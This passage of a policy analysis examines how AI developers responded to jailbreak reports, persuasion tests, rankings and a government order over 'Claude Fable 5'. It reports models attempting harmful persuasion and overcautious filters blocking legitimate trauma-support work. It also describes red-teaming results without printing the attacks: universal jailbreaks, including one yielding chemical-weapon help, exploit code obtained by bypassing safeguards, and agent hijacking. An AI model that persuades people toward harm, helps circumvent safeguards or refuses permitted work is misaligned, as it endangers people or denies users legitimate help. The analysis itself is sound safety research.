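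Google's results are harder to explain. When Kowal and colleagues compared a year of Gemini Pro releases, the rate of attempted harmful persuasion rose and fell with no overall trend. If each release was as likely to do better as worse, there was a 50% chance that the rate would have fallen even without FAR.AI's disclosure. The later increase also depends on the reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time with low reasoning and 25% with high reasoning, which is below the older model's 35%.

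The disclosure probably helped, since Google started work on the problem. But whatever Google changed didn't reliably carry over to its next flagship model.

On March 26, 2026, six weeks after FAR.AI's retest, Google DeepMind (2026) published its own method for measuring harmful manipulation. Only the timing suggests a connection. Before the retest, Google had measured manipulation in Gemini 3 Pro and reported an increase, so it was probably already working on the subject.

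### DeepSeek's disclosures and downloads

DeepSeek admitted R1's weakness on HarmBench in a safety section of the version of its paper that the journal Nature published later in 2025. The section followed months of bad publicity and covers the test set that Cisco had used. The publicity may have prompted it, but peer reviewers could equally have asked for it. Disclosing the weakness is useful to customers, but it doesn't make R1 harder to jailbreak.

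DeepSeek's later models changed in a similarly limited way. In May 2026, Pelrine reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request FAR.AI made without a jailbreak, but that FAR.AI's jailbreaks broke it almost every time. R1 had handled only about half of plain HarmBench requests safely, so DeepSeek seems to have made progress on the easier part of the problem. This pattern would fit either a developer that wanted respectable benchmark scores with little effort or one that sincerely wanted safer models and had only just started.

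DeepSeek had little commercial reason to do more. In September 2025 NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, while security companies were publishing alarming results about R1. The increase doesn't prove that nobody cared about those results, because downloads might have risen even faster without them, and the count starts at about the time R1 made DeepSeek famous. But it would hardly have convinced DeepSeek's managers that weak safeguards were driving users away.

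### xAI's silence and its better scores

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. He used the address xAI lists for such reports and received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

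Grok's safeguards have since improved, at least in some areas. FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.3 but not in Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's leaderboard can't have caused this improvement, because it launched after Grok 4.5 was released.

The rise in Grok's F5 score is a better candidate for an improvement prompted by testing. FAR.AI sent xAI the conversations in which Grok 4.5 had failed, and F5 ranked the model last in August. Grok 4.7 High then scored 48 points higher on F5's test, which is consistent with a response to either result. But "High" probably refers to the reasoning setting, and Cisco found that turning reasoning on made an earlier Grok much harder to jailbreak, so part of the gain could come from that setting. xAI doesn't appear to have credited either test for the improvement.

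It isn't clear that regulators have influenced xAI more than rankings have. Several states require large developers to publish a safety framework, and xAI has had one since August 2025. Eleven months later, FAR.AI could still jailbreak Grok 4.5 cheaply, so a legal duty to publish a framework evidently doesn't guarantee safeguards that work. If the laws had pushed xAI to strengthen its safeguards against catastrophic misuse in general, those outside biology would probably have improved too, but FAR.AI found no sign of that.

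### How developers use comparisons

Developers tend to cite tests in which they do well. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said thousands of hours of testing by the US and UK governments, private organizations and its own staff had shown the model's safeguards to be "substantially more effective" than those of any earlier model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this kind of publicity gives developers a reason to play down a successful jailbreak, because admitting to one would undermine such claims.

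Developers can also choose comparisons that are hard for outsiders to follow over time. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says that its safety results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards because Google had improved its tests, so readers can't use the cards to check whether Gemini has become safer from one release to the next. Google could solve this by running the new tests on the old model too and publishing both results.

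After poor results, OpenAI disputed the test in *Killer Apps*, and Google argued that its failures on FAR.AI's leaderboard weren't severe. Google also argued that a program for reporting jailbreaks is the wrong solution, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They tried the reporting buttons in Google's app and found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no assurance that anyone would act on a report.

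Another defense is that rival models do the same thing. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, when the US government effectively forced it to withdraw its newest models.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, citing national security. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

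The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude but also makes its own Nova models. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, calling the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were equally capable. The statement didn't mention the exploit code, which Anthropic described on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then the company had tested its claim about other models. It reported that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it named for the exploit test, including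 its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

If Anthropic's results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, so this is a better argument than "everyone does it" usually is. Anthropic also said the other models had found the flaws without a jailbreak, so Fable 5 may have been stricter than its rivals. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Even if a weaker model can do the same work, a variation on the jailbreak might have reached Fable 5's more dangerous abilities.

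Anthropic strengthened its safeguards anyway by training a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic says it trained the filter in response to the report, so the cause of this change is unusually clear. But the pressure came from a government order about one model, not from a ranking. Anthropic complained that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. A head-to-head test before the order could have shown whether Fable 5 was unusually weak. If it wasn't, the government would have had to justify restricting Fable 5 but not its rivals.

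### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government also had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, which it was developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale combines scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
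- how easily someone who knows the jailbreak can turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total determines a level from 0 to 4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, a level 4 jailbreak is 64 times (4³) as serious as a level 1. Whoever applies the scale can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

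A jailbreak that gives an attacker no new capability normally gets a 0 overall, however easy it is to find or use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that December, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would get a 0 because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

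This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but it rates a jailbreak of a careful developer's model as less severe when other models have weaker safeguards. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would presumably score 0. If someone released a very capable open-weight model, many serious jailbreaks of closed models could fall to 0 without any developer having fixed them. The scale can help a government decide how urgently to act, but it shouldn't replace a measure of how well each model's safeguards work.

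The Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in November 2026 that, like Anthropic's draft, includes capability, breadth and ease of use. A shared scale would let readers check objections such as Google's claim that some of FAR.AI's jailbreaks matter more than others.

The result would still depend on who grades the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers currently grade them against rubrics researchers can't see, and have an incentive to grade them too low. They want developers to publish the rubrics and let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

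### Private testing

Some of the best-documented fixes came from tests whose results weren't public at the time. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* (2025) reports that US and UK government researchers found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard system instead of patching it. OpenAI's work with NIST revealed two new flaws in its AI agent. OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but researchers combined them with a known hijacking technique and could take over another user's agent half the time.

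FAR.AI also tested GPT-5 before launch and got past all the safeguards that operate during a conversation. According to FAR.AI's newsletter, OpenAI dealt with this weakness before the launch.

| What came before the change | What changed | Evidence for the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Private US and UK government tests | Anthropic restructured its safeguards | Anthropic says so |
| Amazon's report and a government order | Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 | Anthropic says so |
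| FAR.AI's private tests of GPT-5 | OpenAI fixed a weakness before launch | FAR.AI says so |
| FAR.AI's disclosure of its persuasion results | Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme harm much less often | FAR.AI says Google started work on it |
| FAR.AI's and F5's rankings | Grok 4.7 scored much higher than Grok 4.5 | The change follows the results and fits them |
| Public criticism of R1 | DeepSeek published a safety section | The change follows the criticism and fits it |
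| FAR.AI's persuasion retest | Google DeepMind published its own manipulation tests | Only the timing matches |

The changes with the best evidence all followed private reports, although a public government order forced Anthropic to act on Fable 5. Private reports may look more effective than public rankings partly because companies would rather thank a government partner than admit that a low ranking embarrassed them.

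Private testing has practical advantages over public rankings. OpenAI gave the British government unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without guardrails. Private testers can show engineers exactly what failed before any customer uses the model. Public rankings usually come out after release, and often give a score without the conversations behind it.

Private testing is a strong alternative explanation for Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead in the rankings. Both were working with government testers in 2025, when they introduced the layered defenses that other developers lacked. British testers' work with OpenAI from May to August focused on biological misuse, so it doesn't obviously explain GPT-5's improvement on persuasion.

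Developers also share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and a progress update from February 2026. Shared warnings could spread a fix without a public ranking. But the agreement covers Google, whose Gemini 3.1 Pro was still cheap to jailbreak in July 2026, so sharing information has not been enough.

Private testing has a weakness too, since a developer can ignore a report with few consequences if nobody else knows about it, and the public usually hears about the testing only if the developer or tester chooses to talk. Gleave's organization tests models for many developers before release and has contacts at others, but he and Barton-Cooper write that companies still dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes, and don't guarantee that they will act.

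### Lawsuits and business customers

The threat of lawsuits could push a developer to strengthen its safeguards, but it could also encourage silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that documenting a model's risks might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A developer might therefore choose not to acknowledge a jailbreak report, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this could be one reason for silence like xAI's.

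Developers evidently care about the cost of lawsuits. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start. None of this is evidence that a lawsuit has made any model harder to jailbreak.

Artificial Analysis provides a little more evidence that business customers care about safeguards. It says the industry partners behind its Safety Index named the harms it covers as their greatest concerns. These include harms involving weapons and child safety, where most victims would be people outside the business. The index won't cover harms that affect a business more directly, such as leaks of personal data and malicious actions by an AI agent, until a later version.

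If the partners' answers reflect what customers want, customers may care more about harm to others than the café example suggests. But many of the partners sell AI or security products, and the index came out too late to have caused any of the improvements described here.

AI companies also have a good reason to make their models refuse less, because they can lose customers if the models refuse too much. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reports that an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview stopped app developers' safety-filter settings from working. Apps that support trauma survivors became unusable because the model would no longer handle accounts of sexual violence. Anthropic likewise said that many Fable 5 users had complained about overly broad safeguards. After adding its new filter, it promised to keep reducing the number of harmless requests it blocks.

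### Does competition weaken the response?

Competition gives developers a reason to release models quickly and to advertise that they refuse less. It can also weaken their promises, such as the pause commitments they made conditional on their rivals' behavior. With frequent releases, a fix in one model may disappear in the next unless the developer tests for the same problem every time, as Gemini's swings on the persuasion test show.

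A company in a hurry may also block only the attack in the report, which can achieve little. FAR.AI's random search found 63 combinations that broke Grok 4.5. If xAI had blocked one of them, the same search would have found the other 62, and the average cost of finding each would have risen from $58 to $59. Blocking a technique that half of the combinations shared would have roughly doubled the cost.

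Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 was also a narrow fix, since the company trained it to block the behavior in Amazon's report. A narrow fix is less worrying for a model that already has several layers of safeguards than for one that can be broken in dozens of known ways. Still, the figure of over 99% applies only to that technique, not to jailbreaks in general.

One argument that competition helps is that strong safeguards can increase sales. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of partners but could offer Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to everyone. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards. A developer whose safeguards are too weak for a general release would have to give up most of its customers or accept a much greater risk of misuse. This incentive should grow as models become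 more dangerous, as long as governments or developers are willing to hold back unsafe products.

Competitors can also find each other's weaknesses. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, and Anthropic tested the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. A rival has the skill and motive to look hard, but also a motive to exaggerate. When one company solves a problem, others can't easily claim that it is impossible to solve. Google would struggle to argue that Gemini's high persuasion rate was unavoidable when the rates for GPT and Claude were near zero.

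So far, the commercial incentive seems to work best when a developer could lose the right to sell its model. The Fable 5 order put that right directly at risk, and within three weeks Anthropic had a fix and a plan to work more closely with the government. DeepSeek's poor test results coincided with a huge rise in downloads, and its models were still easy to jailbreak more than a year later.

Anthropic has different disclosure rules for two of its jailbreak reporting programs. After the Fable 5 order, it opened a program where anyone can report a hacking jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, and can publish the finding after agreeing on the timing. Its program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons accepts only approved researchers, who need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the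 difference to stronger outside pressure on hacking. Weapons jailbreaks are also more dangerous to publish, which could explain some of the secrecy, but not why researchers need permission to say that they found a flaw and Anthropic fixed it.
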